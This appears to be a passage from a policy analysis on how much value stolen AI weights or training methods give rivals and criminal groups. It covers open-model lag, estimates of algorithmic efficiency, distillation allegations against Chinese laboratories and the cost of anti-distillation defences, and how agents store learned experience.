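*How far behind are open models* counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. The difference may arise because developers tune open-weight models to the public tests. Some of it could also arise because outside companies host the open-weight models for private testing and run them slightly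 badly. In that case, a thief would gain less from stealing a closed model than the private lag suggests, because the free model would perform better if run properly.

For unfamiliar tasks, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. A lag of eight to ten months makes stolen weights worth 9 to 12 points. But all these measurements compare today's open-weight models with older closed ones, and nobody knows yet how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

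A rival laboratory may already have a better model than any it could download. If its best model is only two months behind the frontier, stealing the leader's weights would gain it about 2 points for two months. It could make that gain last longer by training the stolen model further, which a group without researchers would find difficult.

### Models held back from release

These lags are measured from a model's public release, but a thief inside a laboratory's network may find something newer. If a thief steals a model on the day it is finished, the laboratory releases it six months later, and open-weight models match it four months after that, the thief's lead lasts ten months and starts at about 12 points.

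The benefit grows faster than the lag. A lead that shrinks steadily to zero forms a triangle on a graph of lead against time, whose area reflects both the size of the lead and how long it lasts. Increasing the lag from four months to ten makes the triangle's height and base each 2.5 times as long, so the area grows by a factor of 2.5², or about sixfold.

Edwards and Emberson note that their comparison may understate how far open-weight models lag, because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Keeping a model private may also lengthen the lag, since open-weight developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which requires access to the model's outputs. A laboratory that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore makes the weights more valuable to steal and has to guard them for longer.

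### How fast training becomes more efficient

The value of a stolen method depends on how it compares with all the improvements the thief could have had without it. Researchers usually measure those improvements by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given capability, and their estimates vary widely.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a formula for how a model's error depends on its size and training data:

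L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage each year, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the models in their data. If this year's methods make a model behave as though it had 1.7 times the weights and 1.7 times the data, the methods have improved about threefold, because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

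Their central estimate was about threefold a year, the same rate as the halving every eight months that RAND cites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. But a reanalysis with newer data gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The original study also covers only pretraining and ends before the first reasoning models, so it is more useful for describing past progress than for predicting future progress.

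*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, puts more recent progress at about sixfold a year. Its main approach, another statistical model, gave results from 2-fold to 50-fold across different families of AI models. As a check, the researchers also directly compared models of similar capability released at different times. These comparisons gave a median of about tenfold and a range of 2-fold to 400-fold, but the researchers call this method "quite unreliable".

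Comparing two models can give an unreliable estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, presumably because OpenAI trained its model more efficiently than xAI did. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply that efficiency improves about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

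The fastest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, it measures how quickly the least computing used by any model to reach that level fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average across levels was about 60-fold. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

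Some readers of the full post thought these figures were too high. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training for a given score partly because they use more computing power when they answer. MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress, or how little training a developer needs to reach a level that others have already reached. This is the right measure for a follower who can copy known techniques. A frontier laboratory has fewer others to copy, so its progress may be slower.

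A researcher who worked on some of these estimates reviews them in an Epoch AI newsletter and guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He concedes that one of his papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and that this could make the paper's growth rate up to nine times too high.

A stolen method can be expressed as a number of months of ordinary progress:

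months = 12 × log(gain from the method) ÷ log(annual improvement)

This table applies the formula to a method that triples efficiency.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Uncertainty | Value of a threefold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 12 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main approach | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (across model families) | 7 months |
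| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 6 months |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 4 months |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | None given | 3 months |

The uncertainty within each estimate matters as much as the differences between them. Ho and colleagues' interval alone is wide enough that the same method could be worth anything from three months to almost three years.

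Ordinary progress may also reach some actors more slowly than others. If much of the measured improvement came from applying a few methods at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, an actor whose computing power isn't growing would gain little by waiting. Stealing a method that works at small scale would therefore save such an actor more time than the table indicates, but a method that works only at large scale might be useless to it.

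### Whether methods outlast weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the lasting benefit of a stolen method a "generative advantage", but faster progress reduces the value of methods as well as weights. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, a method that gives a threefold gain is worth 7 months of progress instead of 12. Others are also likely to find the method, or a replacement for it, sooner.

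A rough calculation can compare the two thefts in points on the frontier score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold in the year it takes the frontier score to rise 14 points. A threefold gain from stolen methods would then be worth 14 × log 3 ÷ log 15, or about 6 points, which is close to the 5 points from stealing a released model. If methods improve 60-fold a year, the same threefold gain would be worth only about 3 points.

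This assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that the fivefold growth has continued. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which would make a threefold efficiency gain worth more points. Even so, a good method and a good set of weights seem to give advantages of similar size at first. The method is worth more only if it stays exclusive for several training runs.

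Suppose a company spends $100 million on a large training run every six months. With a stolen method that triples efficiency, each run achieves what would otherwise cost $300 million, so the method is worth $200 million per run. If the company would have needed two years to find the method itself, four runs benefit, for a total of $800 million. If the method becomes public after four months, at most one run benefits. The company also gains nothing until it has trained a model with the method, whereas stolen weights work immediately.

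A large advantage can lose its value quickly, as OpenAI's first reasoning models show. One estimate in the newsletter's survey puts their efficiency gain at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which equals about 25 months of ordinary progress at the historical rate of threefold a year. Yet DeepSeek released R1 and described its training procedure just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

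If a spy had stolen both the weights of o1-preview and the method behind them on the day of its release, 12 September 2024, both would have lost most of their value on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that day, with a higher index score than o1-preview (139.7 compared with 135.8), and anyone could download it and read the paper. The spy might still have had refinements that DeepSeek hadn't found, but the basic method was now public.

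The weights of the full o1, released that December, would have kept their value longer. The first open-weight model to score higher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, came out about seven months later, in July. In this case, stolen weights could have stayed valuable for longer than the basic method used to train them.

Rivals could easily see that reasoning models worked, but methods that outsiders can't observe, or that show their value only in very large experiments, could stay exclusive for years. The claim that methods keep their value longer than weights is plausible for these methods, but not for methods in general.

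### Danger that doesn't depend on a lead

For a company or state that competes with rivals, the value of stolen weights depends mainly on how far they are ahead of what the thief could have had anyway. But a terrorist group, as Nevo pointed out, needs only a model that is good enough for a particular task, and that model stays just as useful when better ones appear.

A commenter on *How far behind are open models* says they sometimes program with a small free model, even though they have access to a much stronger one, because the small model is good enough and makes it easier to keep understanding the code.

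If a danger begins at an absolute level of capability, stolen weights that reach that level give the thief an advantage only until open-weight models reach it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes able to help with a certain weapon when it scores 160 on the Capabilities Index. The index doesn't measure this, and a real threshold would depend on specific skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 in April 2026. If open-weight models improved at 14 points a year from Kimi K3's score in July, they would reach 160 in late September.

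A group that stole GPT-5.5 Pro in April would therefore have had the dangerous ability for about five months before anyone could download an equivalent. The ability would have been just as useful in the last week as in the first, even though by then the model was barely ahead of open-weight models. A group that stole the same model in mid-September would have gained only a week or two, so for this kind of danger, a theft matters most just after a model crosses the threshold.

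Once a free model has the same ability, stealing the old one adds nothing, although the danger is now greater because many more people have that ability. In this example, good security would have delayed the danger by five months, which is valuable if defenders use the time. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders fix them. Protection against a new pathogen takes longer to develop and distribute, so a model that helps design pathogens may stay dangerous for many years.

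The delay would be much longer if developers of open-weight models kept the dangerous ability out of them. A group that couldn't download a model with that ability would have to steal one or train its own. If training one cost as much as the estimate for Grok 4, the cost would have to fall 490-fold before a criminal group with $1 million could afford it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that chips give about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. If methods also improve threefold a year, costs fall 3.9-fold a year and the group has to wait about four and a half years. If methods improve tenfold a year, the wait is about two and a half years, and if they improve 60-fold, it is less than a year and a half.

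These waits are probably underestimates, because they ignore the cost of data and staff and assume that the gains apply equally to small training runs. Even on these assumptions, stolen weights could remain valuable to a criminal group for years after they had lost all value to a leading laboratory. To decide how long to guard its weights, the laboratory would then need to know when free models acquire the specific dangerous ability, rather than how quickly they catch up on general benchmarks.

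### When the stolen model can do research

If a stolen model can do AI research, the methods it finds may still be useful after the model is out of date. Stealing weights can then have some of the lasting value of stealing methods.

Suppose a laboratory's methods normally improve threefold a year, a stolen model doubles the pace of its research, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the theft. In those four months the laboratory makes eight months of progress, which leaves it 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times as efficient as it would have been without the stolen model. This gain is useful but much smaller than the threefold gain from the stolen method in the earlier examples. To match it, the laboratory would have to do 16 months of research in four, which is four times its normal pace.

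The laboratory can gain much more from a stolen model that stays private for longer. If it had ten months before a comparable free model appeared, just doubling its pace of research would make it 2.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Once such a model is available, others can speed up their research too, but the laboratory keeps the advantage of its earlier discoveries until others make them as well.

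How much a current model could speed up research is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* judged that the leading companies' gains from using their own models for research were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. The share of code or research tasks that a model handles doesn't measure this speedup, because a laboratory can automate much routine work without discovering useful methods much faster. Experiments may still take just as long, or many of the model's ideas may not work at scale.

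If AI could do all the research itself, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Better methods would give the thief more capable AI researchers, which would find still better methods. Whether this process accelerates depends on the returns to research. Suppose doubling all the research effort ever spent on a problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r. In the standard model, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and gradually slows if r is less than 1. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, some existing estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

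The newsletter argues that these estimates contain two errors in opposite directions. Many assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, research has been more productive than they suggest, and acceleration is more likely. But if much of the improvement came from training at larger scales, they overstate research's contribution. Weighing both, the newsletter's writer considers runaway progress less likely than he did before. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance that automated research will bring a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year.

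Even a model that could do excellent research would be of limited use to a thief with few chips, because the thief would have to run many copies of it as well as the experiments it proposed, some of them at large scale. The possibility that a model could do such research therefore raises the value of stolen weights much more for a rival state or a large company than for a criminal group. The four months before a free model catches up could be enough for such a rival to gain a lead that lasts much longer.

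## Distillation: gaining capability from a model's outputs

The makers of open-weight models may be catching up with the frontier partly through distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's outputs. This requires only the outputs, which AI companies sell to the public, so a developer can do it without the teacher's weights or the methods behind them.

Frontier laboratories also routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model. Terms of service have long forbidden customers to do this to compete with the model's provider, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that no company has acted against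 smaller developers for it.

### Four uses of a teacher

In the original technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers can measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's with a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

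Here p(v) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v, q(v) is the probability the student assigns to it, and Σ means a sum over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student assigns them 30, 60 and 10. D is then about 0.80. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce D, which reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

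A developer who has only the teacher's text usually sees one token, Canberra, and trains the student to make that token more likely. This still pulls the student in the same direction. On average, the error that the training program reduces is

−Σ p(v) × ln q(v) = D − Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

and the last term depends only on the teacher, so the student can reduce the error only by reducing D. But it takes much more text. The teacher would say Sydney about once in every 12 or 13 replies, so a developer would have to ask the same question many times to learn what one list of probabilities shows immediately.

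Most distillation today means training a model on text that another model wrote. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful because it shows how to break a problem down.

A teacher can also grade the student's outputs during reinforcement learning. The student then learns to produce outputs the teacher grades highly, without imitating the teacher's writing. Finally, the teacher can write new tasks for the student to practise on.

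| Use of the teacher | What the developer needs | Does a paid interface usually supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | No |
| Training on answers | Written answers | Yes |
| Training on reasoning | The full text the model writes before answering | Often only a summary |
| Grading | A score, or a choice between answers | Yes |
| Generating tasks | Written problems, perhaps with tests | Yes |

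The table describes what is technically possible, regardless of whether the terms of service allow it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that token probabilities used to be widely available, but many companies have restricted them because outsiders could use them to extract information about a model. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text.

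### A free model as the student

A developer using distillation still has to start from a pretrained model, because a network with random weights would learn little from a few million replies. DeepSeek and Moonshot have their own, and anyone else can download one.

Cheap post-training of an open-weight model is therefore a second way to gain capability without access to guarded weights, with or without a frontier model as the teacher. No company can prevent this kind of training by closing an account. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run, for example, cost $2.6 million. *OpenThoughts-Agent* has published its recorded agent runs, so the next group doesn't have to collect them again.

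The teacher can also be free. A developer who has downloaded it can read its probabilities directly, which makes every use in the table possible. Direct access also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a text and the teacher's probabilities score each token. A free teacher may be an adequate substitute for the strongest models. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the builders of fully open reasoning models have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

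Someone who wants a single skill, such as finding software flaws, doesn't need a model that matches the frontier in everything. If the best free model is about 5 points behind on the Capabilities Index, a modest amount of training on that skill might be enough to close the gap in it.

### What Anthropic and three US agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

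| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says the laboratory wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against written criteria, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use, coordination of tools |

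Together, the three laboratories allegedly used Claude in nearly all the ways a paid interface allows. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers in general also have models generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. It claims to have detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

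Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with "high confidence" from technical records, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this, because the records are private. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and argues for the export controls that restrict their supply of chips. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit extraction ends and standard industry practice begins.

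The US government made broader allegations on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

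The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. It also alleges that DeepSeek used several versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as well as Grok 4, to make training data for R1 and another model. Grok 4 came out about six months after R1, so it could have contributed to later models but not to the original R1.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological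 strength. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

The two governments therefore disagree about both what the companies did and whether it would be wrong. How much capability a student model can gain through distillation matters more for non-proliferation than either dispute, and it would be the same if every exchange had followed the rules.

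### The price of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic hasn't published what the exchanges cost or how long they were. If they averaged 3,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 48 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, they would cost $720,000, or about 1/680 of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

The exchanges may have been several times longer, because agents write long texts as they work. Lambert considers 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange plausible, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At the same price, those would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. The companies may also have paid less than the list price. According to AP, the advisory alleges that they saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk.

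Training on the replies is cheaper than buying them. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses about 42 billion weights at a time, so training a similar model once on 48 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 8,400 H100-hours, or $17,000. A real project would cost more, since very large models use chips less efficiently and developers run many trials, but computing for this stage isn't the obstacle.

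The defences that protect weights don't help here either. Forty-eight billion tokens of text take up about 216 gigabytes, around a fifth of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. The text leaves the company as ordinary replies, so a limit on outgoing data can't block it without also blocking replies to other customers.

Comparing $720,000 with $490 million overstates the savings from distillation, because the larger sum pays for the whole model, while the smaller one pays only for answers to the prompts the distiller thought to write. Good prompts are also expensive to write. Lambert says that getting them is now often the hardest part, especially when they have to match environments for later reinforcement learning. A criminal group with $1 million could afford the answers but would have little left for staff and experiments.

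### How much capability crosses over

Like the agencies, Anthropic thinks distillation matters a great deal. It claims that the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An article in Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

An earlier government memorandum described weaker results. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the memorandum, NSTM-4, to federal departments in April 2026. In it, he accused foreign companies, mostly in China, of large-scale distillation. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, he wrote that the copies don't have the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International reports that he warned they could appear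 comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies get better at detecting distillation. That is a reasonable prediction about future models, which would have less new material to learn from. But a distilled model keeps the skills it has already learned, even if the original model's owner closes the account used to obtain its outputs.

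The claims in NSTM-4 and the September advisory are compatible, because a company could rely heavily on distillation and still end up with an inferior model. But neither claim shows how well the company would have done without distillation.

Lambert thinks it would have done nearly as well. He thinks DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would have at most a negligible effect on its next model, but he takes the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens for the part of post-training that imitates worked examples, and Lambert says ten times as many would be reasonable. By that measure, 150 to 400 billion tokens could noticeably improve a model. Even so, he doesn't consider distillation crucial to these laboratories' post-training.

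One of his reasons is that a teacher's outputs are hard to use well. Researchers have often found that adding text from a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse. Another reason is that imitation is now an early step in a long process. A first set of worked examples can help a great deal when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems, but the laboratory then has to generate and filter more data and train the model with extensive reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace.

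Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes much the same argument. He describes distilled data as a "cold start" that trains the student until it sometimes succeeds, after which reinforcement learning produces the large gains. He doesn't think that losing access to American models would slow Chinese laboratories much. He points out that American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese laboratories could do the same, since China has plenty of experts too, but distil because it is cheaper.

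Millidge also notes that a cold start isn't necessary. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described another model that it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The result was less efficient and rather awkward, but the model did learn to reason. Even this may not be a perfectly clean test, because the public web now contains a good deal of AI-written text, and any base model may have learned from some of it.

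Both men know this work first-hand, which gives their opinions some weight, but they also have an interest in the outcome, since Lambert builds open models and Zyphra distils other companies' models. Their argument is strongest for skills that can be tested automatically, such as mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has a reliable signal. It is weaker for tasks that only a good judge can score, because a frontier model used as a grader could keep helping throughout training. Lambert doubts that this is happening much, since graders are unreliable and the best models are too expensive to use this way.

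Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on Kimi K3, and the timing supports him, since Moonshot released K3 five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. The advisory, however, lists Fable 5 among the models Moonshot distilled for its Kimi models. Both could be partly right. If MiniMax really redirected its traffic within a day, a laboratory can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately, but it still has to turn them into training data and run the training. Earlier versions of Claude could have contributed much more to K3 than Fable 5 did.

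Some evidence suggests that the advantage from a good start can last through later training. In NVIDIA's study of mid-stage training, the benefit of the extra data survived identical post-training, but most of that data was code and discussion rather than another model's outputs. A direct test would train one of two copies of a strong base model on a frontier model's outputs, then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. Nobody has published that test for a model near the frontier, so claims about how many months distillation saves are largely guesswork.

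### What small students learned

Controlled experiments with smaller models have had mixed results. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about 3 billion weights, on solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and on MATH, which contains much harder competition problems. For comparison, they also trained it on the questions and final answers alone. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

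| Training data | GSM8K (easier) | MATH (harder) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teachers' working raised the student's score by about 50 points more than the answers alone did on the easier problems, and by 1 to 5 points more on the harder ones.

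The large gain took very little training. The student went through the 5,238 problems in the GSM8K training set three times, with each example limited to 2,048 tokens. That much training would take one H100 at most about half an hour and cost roughly a dollar. But the student scored below 1 per cent before training, which suggests that it hadn't yet learned to work through a problem and give its answer in the required form. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to do this rather than from any new mathematical ability.

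The difference was similar when the teacher was a free model with 7 billion weights. The teacher solved 87 per cent of the easier problems and 62 per cent of the harder ones, while its student solved about 57 and 15 per cent. The student therefore reached roughly two-thirds of its teacher's score on the easier problems and a quarter on the harder ones.

These results are consistent with both Kratsios's view that copies fall short and Lambert's view that the benefits are very uneven. They don't show how much a student model with a trillion weights would learn. A larger model can presumably learn harder material, and a laboratory would follow the imitation with reinforcement learning, which Allouah and colleagues left out.

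Another study, which did include reinforcement learning, suggests that hiding a model's reasoning gives only limited protection. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained student models, including one with 8 billion weights, on travel planning and simulated customer service. They used an open-weight DeepSeek model as the teacher so they could compare training with and without its reasoning. Students that learned from the teacher's actions alone did better than students trained in the usual way on its full reasoning. The tasks were narrow and scored automatically, but so are many of the programming jobs companies now give to agents.

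Allouah and colleagues also found that their student model learned less from summaries of commercial models' reasoning than from full reasoning, but still learned a useful amount. Companies can't completely prevent distillation, because a customer who pays for an agent has to be able to see what it did.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Libon and colleagues describe three levels of defence. A company can limit how much each customer uses the model, look for coordinated activity and enforce its terms in court. It can put a statistical watermark in the model's text, which may later reveal that somebody trained on it. It can also alter the outputs to make them less useful for training but still useful to customers.

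Anthropic relies heavily on detection. It looks for many similar requests focused on one skill, and shares what it finds with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which affects honest students, researchers and founders too. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies have had mixed success against misuse of all kinds, and that they have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

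Even a good detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be honest. These detection rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever offenders are a small minority.

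Altering the outputs makes the model worse for everyone. Allouah and colleagues tested two such defences on their free teacher. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher away from words that would help a student learn. The researchers' own method, Product-of-Experts, makes the teacher favour words that a weaker model would also be likely to produce. This table shows their results on the easier problems for a student that adapts to the defence.

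| Defence | Teacher's score | Student's score | Time to generate a reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.2% | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 51.5% | 2.9 times as long |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 49.5% | 1.6 times as long |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5.1 points and the student's by 5.2, so honest users lost about as much accuracy as the distiller. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the teacher's accuracy by 5.6 points and the student's by 7.3. On the harder problems, the teacher lost less than 2 points under either defence, but the student lost only slightly more than 2, and replies took 2.3 to 3.9 times as long. Altered reasoning can also be harder to read, which matters to a customer who wants to check how the model reached an answer.

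Antidistillation sampling looked far more successful against a student that didn't adapt, whose score fell to about 34 per cent. Libon and colleagues likewise found that whether a defence appears to work depends on what the evaluator assumes about the distiller. A company that tests only against the simplest distiller could therefore trust a defence that slows its product and does little to prevent distillation.

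A more drastic defence would be to stop selling direct access and offer the model only inside the company's own products. Lambert thinks a company could do this with its latest models, but he doubts any leading laboratory will, because so much of its business depends on other companies building on its models. He expects restricting distillation to be far harder than restricting chip shipments.

### What guarded weights still protect

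Even without a new paradigm, distillation is a reason to think that weight security isn't enough. If a rival laboratory can learn useful coding or agent skills from replies it has bought, it gains part of a model's capability without obtaining the weights. Perfect weight security wouldn't have prevented any of the exchanges Anthropic described.

Stolen weights would still be worth more to that laboratory than access through an account. It would get the whole model at once, including abilities it hadn't thought to ask about, and could run it without paying for access or risking losing it. Distillation would also work better, since the laboratory could train its own model to match the stolen model's probabilities and could read all of its reasoning. A rival that is good at distillation therefore has another reason to steal the weights.

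A small group has few staff to do the work that distilling a frontier model still requires, so it gains more when a well-equipped laboratory does that work and publishes the resulting weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone can then download the distilled model and use the capabilities it learned. Anthropic warns that such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the company training it has no need to copy them.

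A company's refusals can still keep some knowledge out of a student model. If Claude declines to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a distiller can't get that explanation from its replies. Refusals help less when the same skill has good and bad uses. A model that learns to find and repair faults in software has learned much of what it needs to exploit them, and a company that sells a coding agent can't refuse to repair faults.

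Weight security matters most for a model that a company keeps to itself, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. But the company also has to guard its records of the model's internal use, because outsiders could use them for distillation in place of text they would otherwise get by paying for access.

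## What agents learn in use, and whether it can be stolen

Outsiders can distil a model by training another one on records of its work. An agent can also learn from those records without any training, by taking notes and reading them next time. Silver and Sutton expect experience to become the main source of new ability. If they are right, a thief might want an agent's experience more than its weights. How much the thief would gain depends largely on where the agent stores what it has learned.

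### Five places to keep experience

The simplest place for an agent to store what it learns is a set of written notes. Another is a skill library, and several products, including Claude Code, read skills in the same format. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes each skill as a folder containing a text file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. A searchable store of past attempts holds fuller records, including the commands the agent ran and their results.

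The other two places are inside the model. A developer can retrain the main weights on what agents have experienced, or leave them alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Suppose one of the tables of numbers in a network, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. The developer trains two thin tables, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and runs the model with

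W′ = W + BA

Together, B and A contain 262,144 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. In a model with 80 layers and four such pairs per layer, the whole adapter has about 84 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 168 megabytes.

| Where the experience is | Typical size | Who usually holds it | Can another model use it? | How to copy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written notes | A few kilobytes to a few hundred | The user or customer, and the developer if it hosts the agent | Yes | Copy the text |
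| Skill library | A few kilobytes per skill, more with code | Customers and developers; some libraries are public | Usually, though often less well | Copy the folder |
| Store of past attempts | Megabytes to many gigabytes | The customer, and often the developer | Yes, but raw records can mislead it | Export the records and rebuild the search index |
| Adapter | Tens of megabytes to a few gigabytes | The developer, or the customer if the base model is open-weight | Only a copy of the same base model | Copy the file and obtain the base model |
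| Main weights | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open | No, the experience is part of this model | Copy the whole file |

The text files can be very small. The skill files in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) are 300 to 2,000 tokens long, or 9 kilobytes at most. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports learned instructions of up to 86,000 tokens, or about 390 kilobytes. The earlier example of a limit on outgoing data allowed each user ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, which is enough for three of the largest *SkillOpt* files.

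### How an agent writes, selects and reuses a memory

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a fairly simple memory system that goes through the same steps for every task.

1. A small model converts the description of the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this with the embeddings of stored memories and selects the closest.
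2. The software adds the text of those memories to the agent's standing instructions.
3. The agent does the task, and the software records what happens.
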